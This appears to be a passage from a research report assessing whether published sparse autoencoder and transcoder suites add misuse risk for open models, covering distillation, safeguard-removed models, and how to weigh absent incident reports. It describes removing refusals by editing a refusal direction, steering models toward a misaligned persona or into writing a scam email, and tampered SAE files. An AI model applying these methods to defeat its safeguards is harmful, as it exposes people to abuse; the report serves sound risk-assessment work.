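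Their method uses a source model and a target model. The researchers first train an SAE on activations from one layer of the source while it reads questions with their final answers, but no worked solutions. They then freeze the SAE and insert it at the same layer of the target, so that its reconstruction replaces the target's own activation. Finally, they train small LoRA add-ons throughout the target with this loss:

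loss = KL(predictions with the SAE, predictions without it)

KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, so training rewards the target for making similar predictions with and without the SAE. The researchers then remove the SAE and keep the add-ons. They argue that the target learns the source's patterns of reasoning because it has to produce activations the SAE can reconstruct.

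The target in most experiments was R1-Distill, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to reason from the written answers of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The next table shows average scores on six tests for models trained on one of the datasets.

| Method | Source of the SAE's activations | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, no further training | None | 41.18 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions and answers | None | 39.00 |
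| Resa with a published SAE | R1-Distill | 44.99 |
| Resa with the published SAE, trained further | Reinforcement-learning model | 47.28 |
| Resa with a new SAE | Reinforcement-learning model | 47.36 |
| Resa with a new SAE | R1-Distill | 48.06 |
| Reinforcement learning | None | 48.16 |

The published SAE did worst of the four, because it had not been trained on these questions. A newly trained one did better, and its training was included in the $1 cost. Someone using this method would therefore save little by downloading a suite and might get a worse result.

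Among the Resa models in the table, the one that used R1-Distill as its own source scored highest. No other model supplied any reasoning, so the method must have brought out an ability that R1-Distill already had, or changed how it used that ability. Wang and colleagues interpret the result similarly, saying that the necessary features were already latent in the base model.

The researchers also trained LoRA add-ons on two other small Qwen models, then attached them to R1-Distill without further training. The combined models scored 47.86 and 47.54. The add-ons did transfer something useful between models, but the SAE had already been removed by then. R1-Distill could already reason, and all three models had the same architecture. The method requires the source and target to have the same architecture and size, so it cannot copy an ability from a large model to a small one, which is what most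 people want from distillation.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the SAE. The ordinary fine-tuning run suggests that the SAE was essential, but that run also used a different loss, which trains the model to produce the answers in its examples. These examples had only the final answer in the space for reasoning, so they could have taught R1-Distill to skip its reasoning. That might explain why its score fell.

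The Resa loss, as written in the paper, doesn't reward correct answers. Its training signal comes entirely from the SAE's errors. If the SAE reconstructed every activation perfectly, the two sets of predictions would be identical, the loss would be zero, and the model would learn nothing. The errors might guide the model towards useful patterns, as Wang and colleagues believe, or they might act like noise that the model learns to withstand. Repeating the training with the same loss and an untrained SAE would help distinguish these explanations, but the main comparisons do not include this control.

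The search for reasoning features within the SAEs doesn't settle the question either. Wang and colleagues counted features that fired only on the two markers around the space for reasoning, which by Ma and colleagues' standard is closer to detecting a cue than reasoning. The best-scoring layer, at 49.42, had none of these features, while the layer with the most had five and scored 47.66. Wang and colleagues point out that the features and the scores clustered in similar parts of the model. But the scores for all 26 layers fell within four points of one another.

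Differences of that size are common even within a single training run. On a second dataset, the paper reports a score of 48.95 for Resa, the best of ten versions saved during training. The lowest score was 40.87, and the average was 44.6. The scores vary partly because two of the six tests have only 30 problems each, so one more correct answer on either raises the overall average by more than half a point.

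Choosing the best version exaggerates the improvement over the untrained model. This matters less for the comparison with reinforcement learning, because those scores also came from the best saved versions. The average of 44.6 is still more than three points above R1-Distill's starting score, so the training probably helped.

### Choosing signals for a draft model

An outside user's *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* is closer to ordinary distillation because its maker wanted to train a small draft model using signals from a large one. The draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass (*DynaDFlash*, 2026). In the simplest version, the large model accepts a proposed token only if it would have chosen the same one.

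The suite's maker planned to use a method called DFlash, in which the draft model receives activations from the large model as well as the text. *DFlash* (2026) reports that a five-layer draft model without these activations gave only limited speedups, because it had to predict the next words from scratch.

The maker used SAEs to choose which activations to copy, because copying all of them would give the draft model more information than it needs. It scored each feature by how specific it was to code, how much its activity differed between text where the large model accepted many proposed tokens and text where it accepted few, and how much the draft model depended on it. Removing the top 1,000 code features from the five layers that the draft model reads reduced acceptance of its proposals by 18.3%, while removing random features had almost no effect.

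The SAEs had therefore captured signals that mattered for drafting. The model card reports no finished draft model trained on the selected features, so it is not yet evidence that they make distillation more efficient or improve its results. The features were also narrow, and longer training on code made the SAEs worse at reconstructing the model's reasoning text.

A draft model of this kind would be a poor way to steal abilities, because it needs the large model's activations to make its proposals and the large model itself to correct them.

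### Why 54 billion numbers are not a model

The sheer size of some suites might suggest that they contain a copy of the model. Qwen's SAEs for Qwen3.5 27B have twice as many weights as the model itself, because every layer has both an encoder and a decoder connecting 5,120 activation values to 81,920 features:

64 × 2 × 5,120 × 81,920 = 53,687,091,200 weights

With both of the sets that the Qwen team published for this model, the full download has about 107 billion.

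But this total depends on the dictionary size the team chose. They made the dictionary 16 times as wide as the activation, and doubling that width would double the size of the files without adding anything to the model. The outside user's suite for Qwen3.8 27B has dictionaries half as wide, so it contains about 27 billion weights.

An SAE also performs none of the computation between a model's layers, so it cannot write even one word. Given an activation from layer 20, it returns an approximation of that same activation. In the toy example, the SAE turned (3, 4, 2.2) into (3, 4, 2), and nobody could work out from its dictionary what the next layer would do with those numbers.

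A perfect SAE would be even less help in rebuilding the model's computation, because its output would always equal its input (x̂ = x), which is the same function for every model. The useful information in an SAE is its list of directions, which shows the kinds of states the model tends to enter but not how the model gets from one state to another.

Someone could try to learn the missing rules by training a new network to predict each layer's features from those of the previous layer. But they would need a large collection of matching activations, which a suite does not include and which people usually get by running the original model.

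### What transcoders copy

Transcoders come closer to a copy because they approximate a computation. A full set would provide a substitute for every MLP sublayer, and together these sublayers hold most of the weights in most language models. Transcoders can be even larger than SAEs. According to *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), each transcoder in a set published for Qwen3 models has 163,840 features, regardless of model size. At that width, transcoders for all 28 layers of Qwen3 1.7B would contain about 18.8 billion weights, eleven times as many as the model.

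A transcoder suite leaves out the attention sublayers, without which a model would process each token separately from the others. It also leaves out the table that turns tokens into numbers and the final step that turns numbers back into tokens.

The Fudan team has also approximated attention. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes Lorsa, which replaces an attention sublayer's heads (the units that decide which earlier tokens to use) with a much larger set of simpler ones, only a few of which are active for each token. In February 2026, the team combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls Complete Replacement Models, according to *Llamascopium*, the software page of its interpretability group, OpenMOSS. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users trace Qwen3 1.7B's predictions this way.

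| Part of the model | SAEs | Transcoders | Transcoders and Lorsa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning tokens into numbers | No | No | No |
| Attention | No | No | Approximate |
| MLP sublayers | No | Approximate | Approximate |
| Turning numbers back into tokens | No | No | No |

How closely Lorsa copies the original attention weights may depend on how researchers train it. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025), the team started training from the original model's weights for determining which earlier tokens matter, so the finished files might stay close to them. With the team's earlier method, the equivalent weights were not simply copies of the original model's.

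The MLP approximations are also uneven. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in the late layers of Gemma models, transcoder features that match single neurons accounted for 58% of feature activity in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. In early layers of the 4-billion-parameter model, the share was close to zero. A match can also be loose, since their cutoff, a cosine similarity of 0.6 or 0.7, allows the two directions to differ by more than 45 degrees. In one layer of the 4-billion-parameter model, the typical matching feature fired only about a third as often as its neuron, so it missed much of what the neuron did.

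The other features copy the MLP less reliably. They varied more between training runs and poorly predicted how the MLP's output would respond to a small change in its input. Shabalin and Piotrowski also built an approximation from the model's own neurons, keeping only the most active ones and adding a simple correction. It matched the MLP's outputs less closely than the transcoder did, but changed the model's predictions less when it replaced the MLP. Some of what a transcoder learns therefore makes its reconstruction more accurate without making it a better substitute for the MLP.

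Researchers usually avoid this problem by keeping the original model running. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* uses transcoders to change a feature from z to z′ and then adds only the resulting difference to the real MLP's output:

new output = MLP(x) + W_dec(z′ − z)

The transcoder does not have to reproduce the whole output, because the original MLP supplies it. Studies that trace a prediction through cross-layer transcoders use a similar correction. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), an error term at every layer and token adds back what the transcoder misses. Someone without the original weights could not calculate these errors, so the errors would build up from layer to layer. In Ahlers and colleagues' tests, an SAE's errors at just one layer ruined most of Llama's programming answers.

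A limited search found no study in which anyone rebuilt a working model from a published suite without using the original weights, though one may exist. Researchers have had little reason to try this with Gemma, Llama or Qwen, because anyone can download these models. Even a partial copy could perhaps serve as a starting point for further training.

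## What people have been seen to do with the suites

Researchers ran the experiments on refusals, editing and copying, so the results concern what a skilled person could do with a suite in a laboratory. Other people may have used the suites differently, or hardly at all.

A search in late 2026 found no documented case of anyone using a published suite to cause harm. It covered surveys of modified open models, news stories about models that never refuse, the suites' download pages and a US government advisory on distillation. It did not cover the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reports of harm involving AI), the OECD's incident monitor or AI companies' threat reports, so it would have missed any case that appears only in those sources.

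The closest thing to a case of misuse is a demonstration by Korznikov's team, who used Goodfire's paid service to steer Llama 3.1 8B until it wrote a scam email. They were researchers exposing a weakness, and they published their findings.

### Downloads, papers and visitors

Google, Goodfire and the Qwen team post their suites on Hugging Face, which shows the past month's downloads for many of the files it hosts. In August 2026 it showed 58 downloads for *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-SAE-l19*, the smaller of Goodfire's two Llama SAEs. In May 2026, the month of the *Qwen-Scope* technical report, it showed 168 for one set of SAEs from that suite.

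Transcoders made by outside users have sometimes drawn more interest. *Qwen-3 Transcoders*, by the Hugging Face user mwhanna, covers five Qwen3 models, and bluelightai's *Qwen3 Cross-layer Transcoders* covers two.

| Files | Date of the count | Downloads in the past month |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.1 8B | September 2026 | 64 |
| Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B | September 2026 | 55 |
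| *Qwen-Scope* SAEs for Qwen3.5 2B | May 2026 | 168 |
| Transcoders by mwhanna | Late 2025 | 357 to about 1,460 per model |
| Cross-layer transcoders by bluelightai | 2026 | 34 and 368 |
| Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 | – | Not tracked |

These download counts are small, but they don't show how many people downloaded the suites. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts requests for certain files, by default a configuration file, including requests that only check the file without fetching it. One person whose program checks the file every day could account for 30 downloads a month. Someone who fetches a single layer's SAE without the configuration file might not be counted. The figures also exclude copies that people pass on or post elsewhere.

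Longer-run download totals also have problems. In *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, users noticed all-time totals going down and could not tell whether this was a fault or a correction.

The largest gap in the download data is for Google's Gemma Scope suites, which appear most often in published experiments. Hugging Face does not track downloads for *gemma-scope-9b-it-res*, one of the pages with the first suite's weights, or for the page where McDougall and colleagues introduce Gemma Scope 2.

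The models are downloaded far more often than the suites. Farabet and Lacombe (2026) announced in *Inside the Gemmaverse* that Gemma models had passed a billion downloads. That total covers the whole family since its launch, so dividing it by a monthly figure for one SAE would be meaningless. Still, unless Gemma Scope is downloaded vastly more often than the suites with public counts, only a tiny share of the people who download an open model also download an SAE for it.

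Published research is a better guide to what those few people do. Ashuach's team used Llama Scope and Gemma Scope to remove hazardous knowledge, Assogba's used them to resist jailbreaks, and Cywiński's used public SAEs to look for secrets. McDougall and colleagues say the first Gemma Scope supported work on hallucination, hidden secrets and safer training, but they don't say how many papers used it. People who misuse a suite don't usually publish papers about it, so published research heavily overrepresents good uses.

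Download counts leave out people who use a suite only through Neuronpedia, a site that lets them work with it without downloading anything. Users can search more than 50 million features and other directions there. In November 2025 Neuronpedia added Goodfire's SAE for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model "by popular demand". It told users that the SAE had arrived in time for their replies to reviewers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, so the site's operators evidently think of their users as researchers.

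From 22 November, users could also steer that model through the site, and few people own hardware that can run it. The same announcement covered features for a "misaligned persona", a character in which a model behaves badly, and users could steer Llama 3.1 8B with these too. Researchers published the features to study the problem, but the site also lets curious people use them without the powerful computer and programming this once required.

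It is unknown how many strangers have tried. The announcement contains no visitor figures, and Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* promises that the site has no third-party trackers, which may be one reason public estimates of its traffic are hard to find.

### Models that already have their safeguards removed

Someone who wants an open model that never refuses can usually download one that other people have already modified. Several groups have tried to count these models on Hugging Face.

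The most detailed count is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The company's researchers searched for telltale words in English, Chinese and Japanese, collected everything posted by 15 prolific accounts, and had a language model sort the 17,727 results, 30% of which it rejected as irrelevant. Nobody checked a sample of the model's decisions by hand, so the totals are approximate.

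*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) examined 8,608 repositories, pages that each hold one model or one version of a model. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gathered a larger set to study cybercrime. WNYC's May 2026 story *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* describes a tenfold rise since 2024 in models altered by one technique.

| Source | What they counted | Number |
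|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Models that might lack safeguards | 17,104 |
| Sokhansanj | Repositories examined for altered safeguards | 8,608 |
| WNYC | Models altered by one weight-editing technique | Over 6,000 |
| 10a Labs | Original models with safeguards removed | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Compressed copies of such models | 8,164 |

The numbers differ mainly because they are based on different definitions. Lin's team started with anything that matched their search terms or appeared in certain directories and applications, and confirmed from descriptions that 1,218 of the models lacked safeguards. They trained a classifier on those models, which, according to 10a Labs, put the total at about 11,000. WNYC's figure probably includes copies that 10a Labs lists separately.

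10a Labs reports that the models Sokhansanj tested answered 74.1% of unsafe requests. Sokhansanj also found that versions with 14 billion parameters sometimes complied as often as versions with 70 billion. As in the laboratory experiments, a high compliance rate is little evidence that the answers would work.

### How their makers do it

10a Labs describes three ways people produce models without safeguards. Some edit the weights to block the direction involved in refusing, some fine-tune the model on examples with all refusals removed, and others merge a model that has lost its safeguards with one that is better at something else, such as reasoning.

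The first of these came out of interpretability research. 10a Labs trace it to Arditi and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that a single direction largely controls refusal in many open models. So interpretability has already contributed to removing safeguards on a large scale, but through a published idea that people could apply without a suite.

Automation then made the technique much more common. Until late 2025, editing a model this way required understanding its internals and writing some code. A new program reduced the job to one command, and in the following months the number of original models posted each month rose from about 89 to about 338. By early 2026, that program accounted for 54% of new originals. The number of people and groups making them grew from about 640 to more than 1,055.

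A beginner who wants a compliant model in 2026 gains very little from a published suite. Downloading a model that has already been made compliant is easier than searching for a feature or fine-tuning, and the downloaded model needs no steering code.

One skilled producer's work can reach many people. 10a Labs found that a single producer's 192 originals had led to about 1,800 compressed copies by other people, and that three accounts had made 52% of all such copies. Deleting an original does not delete its copies. If a suite helped one producer make a model that complied while keeping more of its abilities, thousands of people could benefit without knowing what an SAE is.

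People have also built these models into other software. 10a Labs identified 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend them, and classified 411 as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or malware. The rest could serve malicious or legitimate purposes. In the cybersecurity tools and malware generators, the malicious behavior came from the prompts, attached tools and interface, with no further change to the model.

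The number of new applications started rising in mid-2025, some months before the one-command program appeared. 10a Labs attribute the rise to easier installation, since 30% of the applications used one model family that a popular service offered by default. Developers apparently took whatever was convenient and compliant enough, which leaves little demand for the slightly cleaner edit an SAE might offer.

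### Whether anyone has used an SAE for this

10a Labs do not mention SAEs, but they do mention a general code library for interpretability, which producers used to find refusal directions before the process became automatic. Some producers therefore knew something about the field. Producers also had plenty of opportunity to use a suite, since by 10a Labs' percentages roughly 70% of the modified models are Llama, Gemma or Qwen models, although suites exist only for some versions of each.

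The producers also had some reason to name their technique, since a new one can attract downloads. Many already do so in a model's name or description, so SAE-guided editing would probably have appeared there if it had become popular.

Occasional use is harder to rule out. For 21% of the originals, 10a Labs found no sign of the technique used. For another 17%, it could tell that someone had edited the weights to block refusal but could not identify the tool. An SAE could have helped to choose the direction for some of these roughly 1,300 models. 10a Labs was also not looking for SAEs, and it searched Hugging Face but not ModelScope, a Chinese model-sharing site.

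10a Labs stopped collecting data for its survey in early March 2026, less than three months after Google released Gemma Scope 2 and about two months before the Qwen-Scope report appeared. The survey provides reasonable evidence about the first Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and Goodfire's SAEs, but almost none about Qwen-Scope.

Some websites claim that Qwen-Scope allows more precise removal of refusals. The claim has some basis, because the Qwen team say on one of the *Qwen-Scope* download pages that SAEs trained on a base model are usually suitable for studying its assistant version, and they supply a demonstration program that pairs the two. But studying a model with an SAE is different from removing its refusals, and the search found nobody who had used Qwen-Scope to remove refusals outside a laboratory. The claim remains unproven until somebody does so and compares the result with an ordinary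 edit.

### How companies are said to copy abilities

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024.

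The alleged method is distillation from the models' answers to a very large number of requests. The agencies say that the companies bought subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers, and used resellers who concealed where the requests came from. When one route was blocked, software switched to another. Some requests were designed to draw out the models' written reasoning, which is useful for training because it includes the steps as well as the result.

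Neither the advisory's summary nor its accounts of DeepSeek and Moonshot mention an SAE, a transcoder or any other interpretability file. The three actions the agencies urge on American companies also all concern outputs: watching for suspicious accounts and traffic, subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive, and sharing information about campaigns.

Most of the models on the agencies' lists are closed, and the companies could not download suites for them. The one exception on Moonshot's list is OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. Goodfire posted an SAE for one of the model's layers in August 2025, and Neuronpedia added others that November. The agencies do not say how Moonshot used the model, but a company that has the weights can generate as many answers as it likes without a suite.

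The agencies also name Alibaba, whose Qwen team knows how to train and use SAEs. They say that in late 2025 Alibaba trained its models on material from Claude and GPT-5 to improve their programming and customer-service skills, among other things. If that is right, a company with unusual expertise in interpretability still copied abilities through text, though it had little choice because those models are closed.

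These are accusations, and the summary gives totals without the evidence behind them. The agencies say DeepSeek copied a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The dates may be approximate, or the agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Such errors would weaken the case against a particular company more than the general description of distillation, which requires only access to a model's answers.

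### Tracing a harm back to a technique

All of these records are limited as evidence about SAEs because people notice a harm long before they learn what technique was behind it, if they ever do. An investigator looking at a scam email may work out that a language model wrote it and, with luck, which one. But a fine-tuned copy of Llama and a copy steered with an SAE could produce the same email word for word, so the investigator might not be able to tell from the text which technique was used.

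Surveys of modified models give better evidence of the technique used than studies of the damage do, because they cover the models themselves and their descriptions. They still depend on what the makers choose to disclose. They also miss steering almost entirely, since steering leaves a model's weights unchanged and produces no new model to post.

AI companies could detect distillation because the requests passed through their own services, but steering on a private computer sends them no requests. Neuronpedia's operators are in the best position to notice misuse of steering on their site, and outsiders would have to rely on them to report it.

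Firm evidence that a suite was used in an incident would usually have to come from the person responsible, through a public boast or files on a seized computer. A steering script that names a particular feature would be conclusive. Incident reports rarely include such detail, because victims, journalists and police mostly need to know who did it and how to stop it.

Tampered SAEs are the exception, because the attacker uses the file itself to do the harm, and the file remains on the victim's machine and perhaps on the site that hosted it. The tampering could go unnoticed for a long time, but once somebody found the fault, they would be able to see from the file how it was done.

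## How much a lack of reported harm shows about open models

The search found no cases of anyone using a published suite to cause harm, but it might have found none even if there were some. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" to geologists of the 1890s who disagreed about how foreign boulders had reached England. One of them credited the saying to Dugald Bell, but Bell argued in 1897 that the lack of traces of the sea was evidence that it had never covered the land, because it would have left them in countless places.

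According to Brewer, the philosopher Elliott Sober explained in 2009 how both ideas can be right. Failing to find something is strong evidence against a hypothesis if the hypothesis made finding it very likely. If finding it was unlikely anyway, the failure is still evidence, but usually weak enough to ignore.

### Putting a number on silence

A likelihood ratio measures how much an observation counts. Here the observation is silence, meaning that nobody has reported harm from a suite:

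likelihood ratio = P(silence if suites help misuse) / P(silence if they do not)

If the ratio is 1, a lack of reported harm is not evidence either way, and if it is near 0, the lack is strong evidence against the hypothesis. The updated odds of a belief are its prior odds multiplied by the ratio. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

The ratio is below 1 if helpful suites would make a report even slightly more likely. An essay on the website Read the Sequences makes this point about a suspected Fifth Column, a hidden group of saboteurs. A lack of sabotage is more likely if there is no such group, so it has to lower the probability of one a little. It doesn't prove that there is no group, because the saboteurs might be waiting to act.

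The following numbers are invented. Suppose that, if suites help misuse, there is a 0.5 chance that someone has misused one and caused harm. Given such a harm, there is a 0.3 chance that investigators identify the method, and then a 0.1 chance that they publish it. The chance of a public report is

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.015

The probability of seeing no reported harm is therefore 0.985 if suites help, and about 1 if they do not. Someone who started with a 20% probability that suites help would multiply odds of 0.25 by 0.985 and get 0.246, which lowers the probability only to 19.8%.

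The next table changes these assumptions while keeping the 20% starting point.

| Change to the invented numbers | Probability of silence if suites help | New probability that suites help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.985 | 19.8% |
| Someone has certainly caused harm | 0.97 | 19.5% |
| Investigators always identify the method | 0.95 | 19.2% |
| Investigators always publish a method they identify | 0.85 | 17.5% |
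| Investigators always identify and publish it | 0.5 | 11.1% |

Even if harm were certain, the chance of a public report about the method would barely change, because so few harms would lead to one. Making publication certain would raise that chance the most, because publication had the lowest probability to begin with.

Three steps may be too few, since *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six that come before an entry in a public incident database. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise AI's part in it, and a record has to survive. Then someone has to report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definitions. If a harm had a 50% chance of passing each step, fewer than 2% of harms would enter the database.

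An example from Mengesha and colleagues suggests how much a database can miss. From figures on chatbot use, they estimate that in 2024 chatbots encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million conversations with people in the United States. They found two matching cases for that year in the AI Incident Database. Most bad replies never become news, and the estimate is rough because it assumes that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT. But the gap would still be very large even if the estimate were far too high.

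These databases are also unlikely to record someone steering a model at home. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that they depend on media coverage and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

### Why a direct test counts for more

Suppose instead that researchers try to misuse a suite and compare the results with those of fine-tuning and ordinary steering. Again with invented numbers, if suites help with misuse, the suite has a 0.3 probability of failing to beat these baselines, perhaps because the researchers chose the wrong features. If suites do not help, the probability of failure is 0.9, because the suite has a 0.1 chance of appearing better through luck. The likelihood ratio for a failure is 0.3/0.9, or one third, so the odds that suites help fall from 0.25 to 0.083, and the probability falls from 20% to 7.7%.

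It would take about 73 independent cases of no reported harm, each like the one in the first example, to lower the probability as much as this one test does.

How much a negative result lowers the probability depends mostly on the 0.3, the chance that the test misses a real advantage. If a poor test would miss one 60% of the time, the probability falls only to 14.3%, and at 90% it doesn't fall at all. Lowering the 0.9 to 0.7 has less effect and gives 9.7%.

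The published experiments are weaker evidence than the imagined experiment would be, because none compared the quality of harmful answers from steered and fine-tuned models. Two SAE methods, CC-Delta and CRISP, also beat some of their rivals. These results therefore justify a smaller drop than the one to 7.7%, though probably a larger drop than the lack of reported harm does.

### When silence misled polio researchers

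Epidemiologists often have to decide whether a disease has gone or has escaped notice. They can use data to estimate how likely a disease is to go unreported when it is still present. Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, tested such a method on wild polio in Nigeria. Nobody has made a similar estimate for harm from sparse autoencoder suites.

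For a clinic to find an infection, the virus has to paralyse the child, which happens in about one case in 200. Someone then has to report the paralysis, a health worker has to collect good samples, and a laboratory has to detect the virus. Multiplying these probabilities gives q, the chance of finding one infected child. Wastewater sampling provides a second route with its own q. For either route, the chance of finding at least one case in a district is

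1 − (1 − pq)^N

where p is the share of children infected and N is the number of children. A large N can make up for a tiny q.

After 23 months without a detection, the model gave an 85% probability that the virus had gone. But the virus had persisted, and in July 2016 it turned up in four patients and four healthy contacts in Borno state. That doesn't refute the model, which had left a 15% chance that the virus was still there.

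An earlier study had reached more confident conclusions. Using data up to March 2015, it estimated an 84% probability that the virus had been eliminated, and a chance of more than 99% that, if the virus remained, a case would come to light by the end of the year. No case did, which by the study's figures would have raised the probability of elimination to at least 99.8%, although the virus was still circulating. Nightingale and colleagues say the study allowed only crudely for missed cases and left out wastewater evidence.

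People who overestimate how likely harm is to be detected can become falsely certain that none occurred when none is reported. Someone who assumed that investigators would surely notice the misuse of a suite could make this mistake.

### The rule of three

Statisticians have a quick way to interpret a run of trials in which something never happened. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives

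p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So after 300 trials without an event, 1% is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

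Even with good data, the upper limit on the rate of harm can be too high to be reassuring. In *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) imagine a drug trial that follows 6,000 patients for six months and finds no liver failure. That is 3,000 person-years, so the upper limit is one case per 1,000 person-years. If liver failure normally occurs once in 100,000 person-years, the trial can rule out only an increase of more than a hundredfold.

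There is no count of attempts to misuse published sparse autoencoder suites. Download numbers don't measure such attempts, and people who try to misuse a suite and fail have no reason to tell anyone.

The rule also assumes that people notice every event. If they notice only a share d of events, the limit becomes 3/(n × d). With 1,000 attempts, the limit would be 0.3% if people noticed every harmful success and 10% if they noticed 3% of them. If they noticed only 0.3%, the limit would be 100%, so a lack of reports would not rule out any rate of harmful success.

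Researchers in other fields treat voluntary reports with similar caution. According to Hammad and colleagues, under regulatory guidance, drug companies should not use such reports to calculate how often a side effect occurs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (Loke, Price and Herxheimer, 2007) notes that studies find substantially more side effects when researchers actively look for them or use checklists. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where residents are asked about burglaries and nobody reports one. This would be much more reassuring if 99% of residents had answered than if 10% had.

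A version of the rule can still give some information about the number of harmful uses. In the first invented example, investigators identified and published 3% of harmful uses (0.3 × 0.1). If each use independently had that chance of being reported, the probability of no reports would be 86% for five harmful uses but only about 5% for a hundred. A lack of reports would then be good evidence against hundreds of cases but almost no evidence against a handful. This calculation assumes independence, but investigators could miss all hundred for the same reason, such as never thinking to look for an SAE.

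### The case for counting silence, and the replies

A lack of reports is stronger evidence that something hasn't happened when people would have heard about it quickly. A column in the Illinois Times describes a sports fan who hasn't heard that the team has traded its star player and reasonably concludes that it hasn't. The columnist's friend reasoned the same way and wrongly denied that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply, because the fall had received little coverage.

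Someone could argue that if a suite made misuse much easier, some researcher would probably have found and reported this. Anyone can download the files, many skilled people study them, and a striking attack would make a good paper. Korznikov's team published their attacks on refusals, and Ahlers's team published their tampered SAEs.

This argument has some force, but it concerns the lack of papers reporting an advantage, not the lack of incident reports. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that if suites help, there is a 0.5 chance that researchers have found the advantage and a 0.8 chance that they would then have published it. If suites help, the chance of seeing no such paper is therefore 0.6, so seeing none lowers the probability that they help from 20% to 13%. This is a much larger change than the one from the lack of incident reports, because researchers know which method they used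 and usually want to publish it.

The surveys of modified models support a narrower version of the argument. Brewer describes a similar argument by the geologist Robert Stern, who infers that Earth had little plate movement between about 1.6 and 1 billion years ago because rocks that form when plates collide are missing from that period. Traces of plate movement survive from before and after, so erosion probably didn't destroy the evidence in between. Similarly, 10a Labs' survey found other ways of removing refusals, so it would probably have found SAE-guided editing if that had been common.

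If a survey had an 80% chance of finding at least one example of the method had it become popular, finding none would lower the probability that it had become popular from 20% to under 5%. This would not be evidence about steering, which such surveys miss.

People may have had little reason to try using a suite to cause harm, because easier methods such as fine-tuning and simple edits are available. This would explain the lack of reported harm even if suites worked well for that purpose. It is also mildly reassuring, because a suite does no harm if attackers don't use it. But attackers might turn to suites if developers found a way to make open models resist the easier methods.

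The suites cover models well behind the leading ones of late 2026, and Goodfire defended its release partly by arguing that the Llama models it covered were too weak to be very dangerous. If that is right, misuse of these suites would seldom do damage serious enough for anyone to investigate. In that case, a lack of reported harm from SAEs on an 8-billion-parameter model is weak evidence about the risk of SAEs for a much more capable one.

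Unpublished failures also make a lack of reported harm harder to interpret. Hammad and colleagues warn that negative results often go unreported in drug research, and researchers who tried an SAE attack and found it no better than fine-tuning might not publish that either. Fifty such failures would be good evidence that suites add little, but if none were published, outsiders couldn't distinguish them from no attempts at all. But researchers may also hold back a successful attack while they warn the developer, as some of them recommend.

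Brewer argues that a lack of reports can be worth taking seriously even when it is weak evidence, because it prompts people to check the assumptions behind it. For sparse autoencoder suites, one such check would be to give investigators a seized computer with a steering script on it and see whether they recognise what the script does.

### "Adds little" and "harmless"

The claim that a suite adds little for someone who has the model's weights is about marginal risk, and it doesn't imply that the suite is harmless. It could be true even if criminals used suites every day, provided they could have done the same things about as easily by fine-tuning. A scam email from a steered copy of Llama wouldn't refute the claim, but an experiment would if it showed that steering gives much more useful answers to harmful requests than fine-tuning does.

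The evidence for this first claim comes mostly from comparisons with other methods and from the supply of models that already comply with harmful requests. It hardly depends on the lack of reported harm.

"Harmless" is a much stronger claim, and one serious case of harm would refute it. It also covers people the first claim leaves out, such as attackers trying to get past someone else's monitor and visitors who steer a large model through Neuronpedia.

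O'Brien's team made only the first claim about their method. The checklist answer that there was no meaningful misuse risk is closer to the second claim, which would need evidence about all of these people.

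## Whether the open record carries over to closed models

Anyone who has downloaded an open model can train a dictionary for it, but only the maker of a closed model can train one for that model. If the maker published the dictionary, outsiders would learn something about the model that they could not have worked out themselves.

The experiments on open models can't measure the harm of disclosing a suite for a closed model. They compare suites with fine-tuning, ordinary steering vectors and edited weights, and an outside user of a closed model often has none of these. A suite might still add little for that user, but for a different reason, such as having no way to use the files. The lack of reported harm isn't evidence about closed models either, because the suites people have had the chance to misuse cover open models.

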